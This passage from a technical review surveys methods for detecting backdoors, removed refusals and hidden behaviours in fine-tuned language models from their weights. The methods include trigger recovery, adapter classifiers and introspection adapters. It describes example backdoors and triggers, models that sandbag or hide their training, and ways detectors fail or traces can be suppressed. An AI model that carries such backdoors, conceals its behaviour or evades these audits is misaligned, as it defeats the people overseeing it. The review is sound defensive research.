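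Bulut's explanation is that the method finds rules that replace one whole token with another at a point that the page examines. An extra request doesn't replace anything. Its telltale token, "ping", was on 11 of the 15 pages, but in scattered rows that the LLM rarely reported. The test in the last row of the table is the closest to real use, because someone other than the method's designer chose the backdoors. One of them disabled an error check, and the LLM missed it in all eight fine-tunes. The samples are too small for a firm estimate, but nothing in them suggests that the success with redirects would carry over. The LLM also had some help with the redirects, since both the brief and the prompt mentioned where requests go.

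### Simple scripts and a cheap comparison of outputs

Once the page exists, a simple rule can find the redirect. Bulut wrote one that looks for rows in which part of a host name or path raises a word that is absent from the example answers. It multiplies the row's distance from the reference fine-tunes by the number of forms of that word in the row. Row 41 has five forms of "invalid", so it scores $9.9\times5=49.5$, which is enough to flag it.

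Bulut compared both readers with a method that runs the models. It runs the base model and the fine-tune on each of the six example tasks with their correct answers, for twelve passes in all, without any trigger. At each position in an answer, it finds the tokens that the fine-tune makes at least twice as likely as the base model does, and it keeps those that recur in at least three tasks. The LLM then reads a page of these tokens instead of the page computed from weights.

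| Method | Backdoored full fine-tunes | Clean full fine-tunes | Backdoored adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, read by the LLM | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 0 of 48 |
| Weights, read by the rule | 40 of 47 | 26 of 320 | nothing to read |
| Outputs, read by the LLM | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 | 41 of 48 |
| Outputs, read by a one-line script | 39 of 47 | 10 of 320 | 25 of 48 |

The rule found as many backdoors as the LLM but raised more false alarms. On a wider set of tests that included changed briefs, the LLM's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on models it should flag and on models it should pass) was 92.8%, against 88.8% for the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. A small statistical model trained on features of the page also found 40 of the 47 when Bulut set its threshold to match the LLM's false positive rate, although choosing the threshold on the test data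 gave it an advantage.

The LLM is easier to move to a new model than the rule. In a small repeat on Gemma 3 1B, the LLM, with the same prompt, flagged all 9 backdoored fine-tunes and none of the 27 clean ones. The rule, with its old threshold, flagged 17 of the clean ones. But a simpler script that used only the size of the top row's score made no mistakes either. The LLM can also use an ordinary written brief, which has to be translated into a machine-readable form for a script.

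The output comparison is a stronger baseline. On full fine-tunes, it caught 46 backdoored models and reading the weights caught 40, a difference that could be chance ($p=0.07$). Seven of these models were caught only by comparing outputs, and one only by reading the weights. On adapters, the output comparison did much better.

The output page works because the backdoor changes the model's probabilities even when the trigger is absent. A fine-tune counted as backdoored only if it followed the redirect in no more than 2% of its answers to prompts without the trigger, so a tester reading those answers would see almost nothing wrong. But where an answer continued with "test", the fine-tune still gave "invalid" a higher probability than the base model did, and this pair of tokens ranked first on 45 of the 47 output pages. Finding the pair requires example tasks that happen to use the affected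 token, but the second table of the weight page has the same requirement. Nobody designed these backdoors to avoid changing the probabilities on prompts without the trigger, and a backdoor that changed them less would be a fairer test of whether reading weights has an advantage over reading outputs.

The weight page failed on adapters largely because Bulut attached them only to attention matrices. The last MLP was therefore identical in the two models, and the second table was empty. The first table listed a form of "invalid" on 7 of the 48 pages, but the LLM flagged none of those pages. Other ways of reading an adapter may do better, such as the two-stage scanner in CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026). According to Bulut, the scanner uses the vocabulary to score every direction that an adapter writes, then searches the suspicious models for a trigger using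 their next-token probabilities. The second stage requires running the suspect model.

### Finding the trigger

Bulut's page can reveal what a backdoor does but not what triggers it. Snigdha Chandan Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks for the trigger in the matrices that read from the residual stream. Dar and colleagues had found that the changes fine-tuning made to those matrices were easier to turn into sensible words.

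Khilar fine-tunes small models to answer questions about capital cities. For example, a model learns to answer Lima when a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito. But if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", a backdoored model agrees with the user and answers Quito. The training data also contains decoy prefixes such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", after which the model gives the correct answer. The decoys make it harder for a method to succeed just by noticing unusual prefixes.

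The model's software cuts the trigger into four tokens: "Qu", "artz", " ledger" and ":". If training has taught a layer to watch for " ledger", the change to that layer's reading matrices should have an unusually large effect on the vector for " ledger". For token $k$ at layer $l$, the score is

$$\sigma_l(k)=\text{average over the reading matrices of }\lVert\Delta W\,x_l(k)\rVert,$$

where $x_l(k)$ is the vector that reaches the layer when $k$ is the latest token. In the first two-by-two example, where $\Delta W$ responds only to the first coordinate, a token with the vector $(1,0)$ would score 5 and one with the vector $(0,1)$ would score 0.

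Earlier layers have changed a token's vector by the time it reaches layer 8, so it would be wrong to use the original embedding at every layer. Khilar computes $x_l(k)$ by running the base model on each token in the vocabulary after each of five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averaging the results. This takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The averages can be reused for every later fine-tune without running the suspect model.

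The method reads attention and the MLP separately in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and keeps each token's best result from these ten readings. It then returns the highest-ranked token that consists of at least three letters. For the "Quartz ledger" model, it returned " ledger", which ranked first among 49,152 tokens. An analyst could then try likely phrases containing that word, though this step requires running the model.

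Khilar fixed the procedure in writing, then applied it to models trained afterwards. It returned one of the trigger's own tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, which are similar in size but different in design. The 14 backdoored models were trained separately but had only six different trigger phrases between them. The procedure also succeeded on all six backdoors in a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar didn't count these because that model had learned the underlying task poorly. All of the triggers were pairs of uncommon words at the start of the prompt. The method cannot return a trigger made of digits, because it discards digit tokens.

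### Why reference fine-tunes matter

The raw scores are a poor guide to what a particular fine-tune learned. Khilar compared the token scores of two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same base model and found a correlation of 0.78, which means about 61% of the variation in one set of scores is predictable from the other. Training tends to strengthen the same directions in a given base model whatever the data, so tokens that lie along those directions score high every time.

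The remedy is to measure how unusual each score is for that token. Khilar takes at least five clean fine-tunes, subtracts them from one another in pairs (five models make ten pairs), and computes every token's score for each pair. If $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the average and standard deviation of those scores, the suspect's score becomes

$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

Suppose a common word scores 9.0 in the suspect and averages 8.8 in the clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z-score is 0.5. If " ledger" scores 4.0 in the suspect and averages 2.0 in the clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.25, its z-score is 8. Ranking by z-score instead of raw score moves " ledger" from far down the list to the top.

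To score the suspect, Khilar subtracts a clean fine-tune rather than the base model. The difference therefore includes the weight changes from the clean fine-tune's training, with their signs reversed. But the score measures only the size of the difference, and the differences between pairs of clean fine-tunes contain the same kind of contamination.

Khilar writes that the method recovers nothing without this standardisation, and in a test on three trigger designs, raw scores found none of the triggers while standardised scores found all three. The paper's development results are more mixed. Raw scores taken against one clean fine-tune found the trigger in 11 of 12 designs on SmolLM2 and 3 of 3 on Qwen, but in 0 of 3 on both GPT-2 and Pythia-410m. Standardised scores worked on all four models. An analyst can't tell in advance whether raw scores will work on a given base model, so the reference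 fine-tunes are still worth having.

The references don't need to come from the suspect's own task, because references trained on an unrelated task gave 6 of 6 triggers, as did references trained on the same one. The training settings matter more. The method always returns some token, even for a clean model, so deciding whether a backdoor exists requires a threshold, which Khilar set using clean models. Two clean fine-tunes trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate then scored 5% and 6% above it. Rescaling every weight difference to a typical size before scoring removed both false alarms, and every backdoor in that test was still detected. The test included only six clean models, so its false positive rate is much less certain than Bulut's. Bulut has not tested references trained with different settings, and siblings collected from Hugging Face as references would have many different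 settings.

Standardising against clean models doesn't fully answer the objection, based on Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls, that a word can stand out just because it was frequent in training. Both words of "Quartz ledger" also appear in two decoys, so each occurred in training about three times as often as "tally" or "Basalt". Khilar's development results provide some evidence that frequency isn't the whole explanation. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the raw score of " protocol" ranked between first and fifth in three backdoored models and 107th in a comparison model trained on honest answers. That is still very high out of 49,152 tokens, so the word's presence in training probably accounts for much of its high rank, and the backdoor for the rise from there into the top five.

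### A trace that is not the mechanism

Restoring the weights that contain a trigger's trace may not disable the trigger. Khilar restored every weight that the method had scanned to its base value, but attack success, the share of triggered prompts on which the model accepts the user's wrong answer, was still 0.97.

The behaviour was spread redundantly over the early layers. Restoring any four neighbouring layers did not remove it, and Khilar had to restore all of the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model. This is probably because the base model's own layers already pass the word "ledger" along, as they do any word, and later layers can learn to react to it. If so, the changes in the scanned matrices are a by-product of training on the trigger, or one of several ways the trigger works.

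Conversely, in one Qwen model, the method still ranked one of the trigger's tokens first after retraining the early layers on clean data had completely destroyed the backdoor. A readable trace is therefore evidence of what someone trained into a model, but the analyst has to run the model to learn whether the behaviour is still there. A missing trace is even weaker evidence, because an uploader who knows the method can suppress the trace without weakening the backdoor.

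The recovered word can still be used to suppress the backdoor. In six backdoored models, Khilar deleted the word from each prompt, and average attack success fell from 1.00 to 0.05 with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Editing the early layers so that they no longer responded to the word's direction reduced attack success to 0.10. In a larger group of 17 backdoored models, another round of training on clean data, which a cautious user might try first, left attack success at 0.99.

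## Classifiers trained on adapter weights

Reading weight differences as words exposed none of the 48 backdoored adapters in Bulut's experiments. Another approach classifies adapters without interpreting their weights. A researcher trains hundreds of LoRA adapters, plants backdoors in some, and fits a classifier that separates the two groups using only their weights. Adapters suit this approach because each takes little compute to train and the files are small. Anyone who downloads a new adapter can then use the classifier to check it for a backdoor without knowing the trigger or running the model.

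### Different files for the same update

An adapter file contains the thin matrices $B$ and $A$, but the model uses only their product, and infinitely many pairs have the same product. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $G$,

$$(BG)(G^{-1}A)=BA.$$

For example, a two-by-two update of strength 5 could move the output along $(0.6, 0.8)$ when the input matches $(1, 0)$. One file could store this update as the column $(3, 4)$ and the row $(1, 0)$, and another as the column $(30, 40)$ and the row $(0.1, 0)$. The two adapters behave identically, although their columns differ tenfold. At rank 16, $G$ can also mix the sixteen columns of $B$, and the two files may then look nothing alike. A classifier that takes in the raw entries could learn arbitrary details of the factorisation instead of what the training changed.

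Multiplying $B$ by $A$ removes the ambiguity but produces 16.8 million numbers for a typical matrix. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, get the same information from the thin matrices. They use QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into a part $Q$, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and a small square part $R$, which holds the lengths and overlaps of the original columns. If $B=Q_BR_B$ and $A^T=Q_AR_A$, then

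$$BA=Q_B\,(R_BR_A^T)\,Q_A^T.$$

The matrix in brackets is only $r$ by $r$. The two $Q$s place it in the larger space without stretching anything, so it has the same singular values as $BA$. Computing the singular value decomposition of this small core and multiplying by the $Q$s gives the singular directions too. In the example, the first file's column and row have lengths 5 and 1, and the second file's have lengths 50 and 0.1, so the core is 5 in both cases. For a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this method takes roughly 1/128 of the arithmetic needed to decompose the full product.

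Two small ambiguities remain. The sign of each piece is arbitrary, so Han and colleagues fix it by convention. If two singular values are equal, their directions can also rotate into each other.

### Predicting an adapter's task and performance

W2T converts each piece of the update into a vector, and a small transformer combines the vectors from all the adapted matrices into one description of the adapter. Han and colleagues trained it on collections of adapters with known properties and kept a tenth of each collection for testing.

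It was best at predicting performance. For adapters of Llama 3.2 3B, it estimated the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with an average error of 0.32 percentage points and a correlation of 0.99 with the true scores. A simple neural network that took in the raw $B$ and $A$ had an error of 1.29 points and a correlation of 0.72. Two other, more elaborate networks reached correlations of 0.89 and 0.92 on the same raw entries, so ignoring the ambiguity makes the task harder but not impossible.

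Predicting what an adapter had learned from was harder, at least for language. W2T identified the emotions expressed in an adapter's training text with an AUC of only 0.61. It did better on adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, with 0.90 for facial features and 0.74 for the traits of bird species. Han and colleagues also reused the version trained on ARC-Easy scores to search a mixed pool for adapters with the same task. On a scale where 100 means the best matches all come first, it scored 99 for harder science questions from the same source as ARC-Easy. It scored only 25 for school maths, compared with 33 for comparing the raw weights.

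### Twenty numbers per adapter

Detecting a backdoor is a narrower problem than describing an adapter. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from the idea that a typical backdoor is one simple rule, linking a trigger to a response, and should therefore concentrate the update in a few directions. They take the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in layer 21 and compute five statistics for each:

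- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the update
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of the shares, which is low when a few singular values dominate
- the kurtosis of the update's entries

If $p_j$ is singular value $j$ divided by the sum of them all, the top share is $p_1$ and the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j.$$

Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the top share is 0.8 and the entropy is $0.8\times0.223+2\times0.1\times2.303\approx0.64$. Singular values of 4, 3 and 3 have a top share of 0.4 and an entropy of $0.4\times0.916+2\times0.3\times1.204\approx1.09$, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three values. Under the researchers' hypothesis, the first set looks more like a backdoor.

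The twenty numbers go into a logistic regression, which multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated a separate detector for each of three base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B), using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. The clean ones came from eight ordinary datasets of instructions, maths, code and other tasks. Half of the poisoned ones had the trigger "cf" and half had "Important update:", and between 1% and 5% of their training examples were poisoned. They then tested each detector on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters, and all three detectors classified every adapter correctly.

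The shape of the update mattered more than its size. When the researchers used one statistic at a time on the calibration adapters, the average AUC was 0.75 to 0.83 for the top share, 0.79 to 0.98 for kurtosis, and 0.57 to 0.61 for overall size, depending on the base model. They also scored the strongest direction of the Llama adapters' output matrices against the vocabulary to look for the attacker's word, a form of "HACK". With 5% poisoning, the word ranked about fifth on average. With 1%, it was nearly always outside the top 20, but the classifier still caught these adapters, so it can evidently detect backdoors that an analyst couldn't read as words.

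The test adapters were new, but they resembled the calibration adapters. They had the same two triggers and poisoning rates, and the clean ones were trained on four of the same eight datasets. Fifty clean adapters are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. The adapters seem to have changed only layer 21, whereas adapters that people share usually change many layers.

### New kinds of attack

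An attacker can choose a trigger that no classifier has trained on. The best data for testing classifiers on such triggers is PADBench, a benchmark of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters that Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) made and published with *PEFTGuard*. Their classifier, also called PEFTGuard, is a neural network that takes in the full product $BA$ for the query and value matrices of every layer. For Llama 2 7B, that is 64 matrices, or about a billion numbers per adapter. The classifier was between 98% and 100% accurate on Llama 2 7B adapters with attacks it had trained on.

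Sun and colleagues then trained the classifier on one attack and tested it on others. They used four attacks, all planted in adapters that sort news stories by topic. The triggers were a fixed sentence, a rare word, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical style of writing. Of the twelve combinations of a training attack and a different test attack, six gave an accuracy of exactly 50%, which is chance, and five gave between 54% and 64%. The only good result was 95%, when the classifier was trained on sentence structure and tested on biblical style.

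The AUCs were much better, averaging 0.82. After training on the fixed sentence, for example, the classifier had an AUC of 0.965 on biblical style but an accuracy of 64%. It ranked nearly all the backdoored adapters above the clean ones, but the threshold learned from the old attack was wrong for the new one. A monitor couldn't correct the threshold because it would have no labelled examples of the new attack.

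In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) try to make a classifier that depends less on the details of known attacks. They divide each matrix among its attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, and summarise each head's singular values in 16 numbers, such as the stable rank and the entropy. A logistic regression then classifies the adapter from these numbers. On the four news-sorting attacks, they compared their method with PEFTGuard and a detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. The table gives average AUCs on attacks absent from the training data.

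| Attacks in the training data | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Three | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.47 |

The novelty of the attacks probably doesn't explain the poor results in the right-hand column, since the detector did about as badly on known attacks, with AUCs of 0.41 to 0.64 on three of the four. Pitzalis and colleagues tested a version that reduces each adapter to five numbers instead of twenty, and PADBench contains only two of the four attention matrices. Their tests suggest that the perfect result on 3-billion-parameter models came from a favourable setting, but they don't show that the twenty-number version is worthless.

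PEFTGuard's 0.84 is also a low estimate. Pitzalis and colleagues stopped its training after 24 hours and almost three passes through the data. Sun and colleagues, who trained on three attacks with a more elaborate procedure and averaged several networks, reported AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 and accuracies of 90% to 95% on the fourth attack. Z-PEFT's clearest advantage is training speed, since the whole procedure took 31 minutes.

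Training on a variety of attacks therefore helps, but a new attack may still differ from those in the training data. In their broadest test, Pitzalis and colleagues trained on several datasets, attacks and kinds of adapter, leaving out one attack at a time. The AUC was between 0.88 and 0.998 for the four attacks on news classification, but fell to 0.64 for a backdoor that makes a chat model produce toxic text when it sees the word "SolidGoldMagikarp". This was despite the training data including a similar attack on the same underlying dataset, triggered by a sentence mentioning Manchester United. The same kind of classifier had separated the "SolidGoldMagikarp" adapters perfectly when its training data included examples of that attack.

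### Larger models

A change of base model can be just as damaging. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studied adapters that turn a language model into a security filter, which labels each incoming prompt as an attack or as benign. The backdoor makes the filter label attacks as benign if they begin with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference in the style of internet standards documents. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones made the trigger work every time, and accuracy on ordinary prompts was still about 96%.

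Lelle looked for a single statistic that would expose these adapters. For each of the 196 adapted matrices, Lelle computed the typical size of an entry in the update,

$$\frac{\lVert BA\rVert}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\,d_{\text{out}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the matrix's dimensions. The standard deviation of these sizes across the 196 matrices separated 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones perfectly. It takes under a second to compute on an ordinary processor. The margin was thin, however: the highest clean value was $1.052\times10^{-4}$ and the lowest poisoned value was $1.062\times10^{-4}$.

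Measures of how concentrated the singular values were did little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64, nearly the reverse of what Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found. One reason may be that Lelle's adapters also changed the MLP matrices, which grew by 2% to 3% in the poisoned adapters, compared with about 1% for the attention matrices. Another reason may be the attacker's goal. Teaching a model to write "HACKED" adds a new response, which could well need a dominant direction of its own, whereas Lelle's backdoor only makes the model choose the other of two answers it already gives.

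The statistic then failed on a larger model from the same family. The table shows AUCs for two of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried.

| Base model | Clean and poisoned adapters | Variation in size across matrices | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 and 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

None of the 19 statistics had an AUC above 0.70 at 7 billion parameters. Lelle traces the failure to the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Poisoning raised the variation statistic by about four times its standard deviation among clean adapters at 1.5 billion parameters, but by only a quarter of the standard deviation at 7 billion. The statistic ranged from $5.73 \times 10^{-5}$ to $6.00 \times 10^{-5}$ for adapters with seed 1 and from $6.23 \times 10^{-5}$ to $6.42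 \times 10^{-5}$ for those with seed 42, regardless of how many poisoned examples they were trained on.

The two Qwen comparisons don't match exactly. The smaller model's poisoned adapters were each trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples, while six of the larger 7B model's 19 poisoned adapters were trained on only three or five, and their backdoors seldom worked. Such weak backdoors would lower any detector's AUC, but they can't fully explain the difference. The three 7B adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples had backdoors that worked 96% of the time, yet their average value was the same as the clean adapters'. The larger model was also easier to attack, since the smaller one needed about 23 poisoned examples for a comparably reliable backdoor.

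The perfect score on Llama is weak evidence. A statistic unrelated to poisoning has a one in ten chance of separating three adapters from three others perfectly, in one direction or the other. About two of the 19 statistics should do so by luck. Four did, but three of these were averages of the same sizes over different sets of matrices.

Lelle suggests that the best statistic may depend on what the model learned to react to. The Qwen 1.5B adapters reacted to almost any mention of an RFC. The Llama adapters, trained on the same data, reacted to the opening letters "per", so even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" switched the backdoor on. Learning a narrow reaction might change a few matrices a lot, while learning a broad one might change many matrices a little. If so, an analyst would need to know something about the trigger to choose the right statistic. Lelle also tested the adapters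 by running them with a set of possible triggers, and the thresholds for that test worked on both other base models without adjustment. The test is reliable only when some of the possible triggers resemble the real one.

### Malice or an unusual recipe

A classifier's score depends on everything that shaped the weights, including settings unrelated to malice, such as the adapter's rank. Lelle's threshold for rank-16 adapters flagged none of the six rank-8 adapters, though three were poisoned, and all six rank-32 adapters, though three were clean. Setting a new threshold for each rank solved the problem, and an adapter's configuration file normally states its rank. But the file doesn't have to state the random seed or describe the training data, and these may affect the weights just as much.

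Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on AdaLoRA adapters, which use a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training. The AUC was 0.000, so the classifier rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. When they trained it on AdaLoRA adapters instead, its accuracy was 100%. However, on average, only 11% of triggered requests to the backdoored AdaLoRA models got the toxic response that the attacker wanted. The classifier is therefore probably detecting a difference in the training data, whether or not the model learned the intended behaviour. Sun and colleagues count these adapters as backdoored because even occasional toxic output is a risk.

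*SilentCall* (2026), which describes backdoors that make AI agents secretly use software tools, runs a stricter test. It compares each poisoned model with a benign one trained with the same settings on the same data, minus the poisoned half. At both model sizes tested, the poisoned model's weights had moved further from the base model's. The difference remained at equal numbers of training steps, so longer training doesn't explain it. Poisoned data does seem to have its own effect on the weights, at least when it makes up half of the training data. But a monitor rarely has such a benign model for comparison.

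Even a perfectly controlled comparison of this kind wouldn't establish malice, because the trigger also stood out in the weights of Petrowitsch and colleagues' harmless controls, which were trained on data containing it. Lelle's experiments and those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used clean adapters trained without the trigger, so their classifiers might flag a harmless adapter whose training data repeats an unusual phrase, such as a company's standard opening line. Nobody has measured how often this would happen.

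Adapters that strangers have uploaded to a public repository would be a better test, because they vary in all these respects at once. No published study appears to have tried any of these classifiers on them. Pitzalis and colleagues acknowledge that PADBench can't represent the full variety of adapters in use.

### Public models with refusals removed

For complete models, a test on public uploads does exist. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tried to detect models whose uploaders had removed their tendency to refuse harmful requests. The usual technique, abliteration, finds a direction $\hat r$ in the residual stream that is associated with refusing, then removes it from the matrices that write to the stream:

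$$W'=W-\hat r\hat r^TW,\qquad \Delta W=-\hat r\,(\hat r^TW).$$

The weight difference is a single column times a single row, so it has rank 1. Hurtado measures how close a difference is to rank 1 by dividing the largest squared singular value by the sum of all the squared singular values (the reciprocal of the stable rank), then averaging over writing matrices from the middle layers. A pure abliteration scores 1. A matrix with singular values of 8, 1 and 1 would score 0.97, and one with values of 4, 3 and 3 would score 0.47.

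The test set contained 57 public models with their refusals removed and 37 benign fine-tunes and merges, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The weight score alone had an AUC of 0.90. Hurtado also ran each model on harmful and harmless prompts and measured how much of the base model's separation between their activations remained along the refusal direction. This activation test had an AUC of 0.84, and combining it with the weight score gave 0.95. The combination helps because the activation test can miss models made with Heretic, which may remove refusals along several directions, while the weight score still detects the edit.

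When Hurtado set the threshold using other model families, the weight score detected 72% of the altered models and wrongly flagged four of the 37 benign ones (11%). The combined test detected 90% with the same number of false alarms. Hurtado also tested the effect of a modest mistake about the parent by comparing one abliterated chat model with the original base model instead of the chat version it came from. Its weight score fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough for detection.

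These results are more realistic than those on laboratory adapters, but they show no improvement in identifying intent. The weight score responds to any edit dominated by one direction, so it can't distinguish removing refusals from strengthening them. The benign group included no models with strengthened refusals.

Adapters would make the confusion worse because LoRA limits the number of directions in which the weights can change. A single direction dominated most matrices in the AuditBench adapters, which taught habits such as flattery, so many of these adapters could resemble abliterated models by Hurtado's measure. No weight-based detector of removed refusals seems to exist for adapters.

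## Training a language model to describe a weight difference

An analyst can use a classifier's score to flag a suspicious fine-tune, but a written description could also explain what its training changed. Goel and colleagues developed Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT) to produce these descriptions. Given a base model $M$, a fine-tune $M'$ and a question about how they differ, the task is to answer in ordinary language. Nobody can grade the answers for a stranger's fine-tune, because only the stranger knows what went into it. It is much easier for a researcher to choose the answer first and then train a fine-tune that makes it true.

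### One adapter for many fine-tunes

To make a fine-tune whose answer is "Harry Potter", Goel and colleagues told an off-the-shelf language model to act as a Harry Potter fan, collected its replies to a set of questions, and trained the base model on them. For their main test, they hid each behaviour behind a "SEP code" trigger with three random digits, like the one in the basketball fine-tune. They made 4,760 of these fine-tunes, each a rank-1 LoRA adapter with its own topic. They used 4,660 for training and held out 100 for the test.

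Next they trained one more LoRA adapter, $A$, of rank 16. They attached $A$ to one fine-tune after another, asked "What topic were you trained on?" each time, and adjusted $A$ to make the known answer more probable. The fine-tunes themselves stayed frozen. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(A)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\ln P_{M_i\oplus A}\left(y_{i,t}\mid q,\,y_{i,<t}\right),$$

where $M_i\oplus A$ is fine-tune $i$ with $A$ attached, $q$ is the question and $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of the correct answer. If the model gives "Harry" a probability of 0.5 and then "Potter" a probability of 0.8, that fine-tune adds $-\ln 0.5-\ln 0.8\approx0.92$ to the sum. The contribution falls to zero as both probabilities approach 1.

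The question and $A$ are the same for every fine-tune, so if the answer is "Harry Potter" for one and "the NBA" for another, the difference must come from the fine-tunes' own weights. An analyst can then attach $A$ to a fine-tune that wasn't used to train it and ask the same question. The analyst has to run the model but doesn't need to know the trigger. The method works only for fine-tunes of the base model that $A$ was trained with.

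The weight difference affects the model's answer in the same way it affects any other output, and the model never receives it as a list of numbers. Goel and colleagues leave open whether DIT mainly interprets weights or the activations they produce.

### Topics, headlines and triggers

An LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. On Qwen3 4B, DIT averaged 4.76 for the 100 unseen topics. For comparison, Goel and colleagues asked each fine-tune twenty ordinary questions without the trigger and had another LLM guess the topic from the replies. These guesses scored 1.38. Adding the trigger to all twenty questions raised the score to about DIT's level, so the adapter did roughly as well as a tester who already knew the trigger.

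Every training fine-tune had the same style of trigger, so the adapter might have learned to imitate a SEP code. To check, the researchers made fine-tunes that react to a zero-width space, an invisible character. DIT scored 4.66 when the character came at the start of the message and 4.58 when it came at a random position. The adapter also worked on higher-rank LoRA fine-tunes. It did well on full fine-tunes of Gemma 3 4B and less well on those of Qwen3 4B.

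A second experiment used news headlines instead of hidden topics. For each of 8,860 invented headlines, an LLM wrote 100 different stories that conveyed the headline without repeating it, and a fine-tune learned to write such stories. A new DIT adapter was trained on 8,760 of these fine-tunes to state the headline, and it scored 4.22 on the remaining 100. It also did better than asking the fine-tune for a story and summarising it, although the information wasn't hidden, since the stories themselves conveyed the headline.

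Neither adapter could do the other's job, as these scores for Qwen3 4B show:

| Method | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Asking the fine-tune directly | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The new-trigger test is therefore narrower than it first appears, because the trigger changed but the hidden behaviour was still a fan's enthusiasm for some topic.

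Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic. These adapters got 0 out of 100 right on each of five base models. This is consistent with random guessing, which would average 0.5 correct answers in 500 attempts. Adapters with 1% accuracy would very probably have got at least one right.

They suggest that finding a trigger is harder than finding a behaviour. To report the behaviour, the adapter only has to set off some version of it and name it, but to report the trigger it would have to work backwards through the computation that recognises the trigger. They compare this to a program that prints "yes" only for a password it stores in scrambled form. Anyone reading the program can see that it might print "yes", but not which password makes it do so. They call this explanation partly speculative. Khilar's method of scoring tokens recovers words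 from a trigger but doesn't describe the behaviour, so the two approaches might be useful together.

### Larger models and more varied training

Goel and colleagues attributed the poor transfer between tasks to training data that was too small and too uniform. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used the same design with 682 fine-tunes in eight categories, including backdoors, odd habits, harmful role-play and concealed abilities. They also used a much larger base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and added a second training stage that trains the adapter to produce accurate reports rather than invented ones.

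They consider the larger model the most important of these changes. In a separate comparison of Qwen3 models, the share of reports that named the right behaviour rose from 38% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77% at 14 billion. The fine-tunes in that comparison were new but came from categories used in training. Training on more categories helped less with fine-tunes from unfamiliar categories. On the AuditBench models, which their makers had trained not to confess, an adapter for the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 1.9% of the time after training on one category and 10.0% after five, with no further gain from seven.

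The 70-billion-parameter version did better on AuditBench. An automated investigator with the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in the same comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58% for their best tool, so the lead may be small. The adapter produced at least one correct report for 50 of the 56 models.

The adapter's reports were sometimes accurate but missed the main point. Shenoy and colleagues tested a model trained to exploit 52 scoring biases, as in the truncation experiments. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of these biases, compared with 2 without it, but never the underlying aim of maximising its score. In another test, they built nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter's reports revealed the loss of refusals in seven of them, but never mentioned the cipher.

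The adapter also tends to report behaviours from its training data in models that have none of them. In one test, claims of deliberate underperformance appeared in 33.0% of answers from two models that did underperform deliberately, and in 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that didn't. An analyst would therefore learn little from a single claim. The difference between the two rates is informative, but measuring it requires many answers and a set of comparison models.

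Memorisation may be part of the problem. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that an introspection adapter for Qwen3 14B had almost memorised its 520 training models after 300 steps. They made extra training examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tunes,

$$\lambda W_i+(1-\lambda)W_j,$$

and having an LLM combine the two descriptions. This costs almost nothing, because nobody has to train another fine-tune. On AuditBench it raised the share of correct reports by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to about 20%. For the hardest group of models, the gain was only 0.36 points. Averaging can only recombine behaviours that are already in the training set.

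### Public fine-tunes with unplanned side effects

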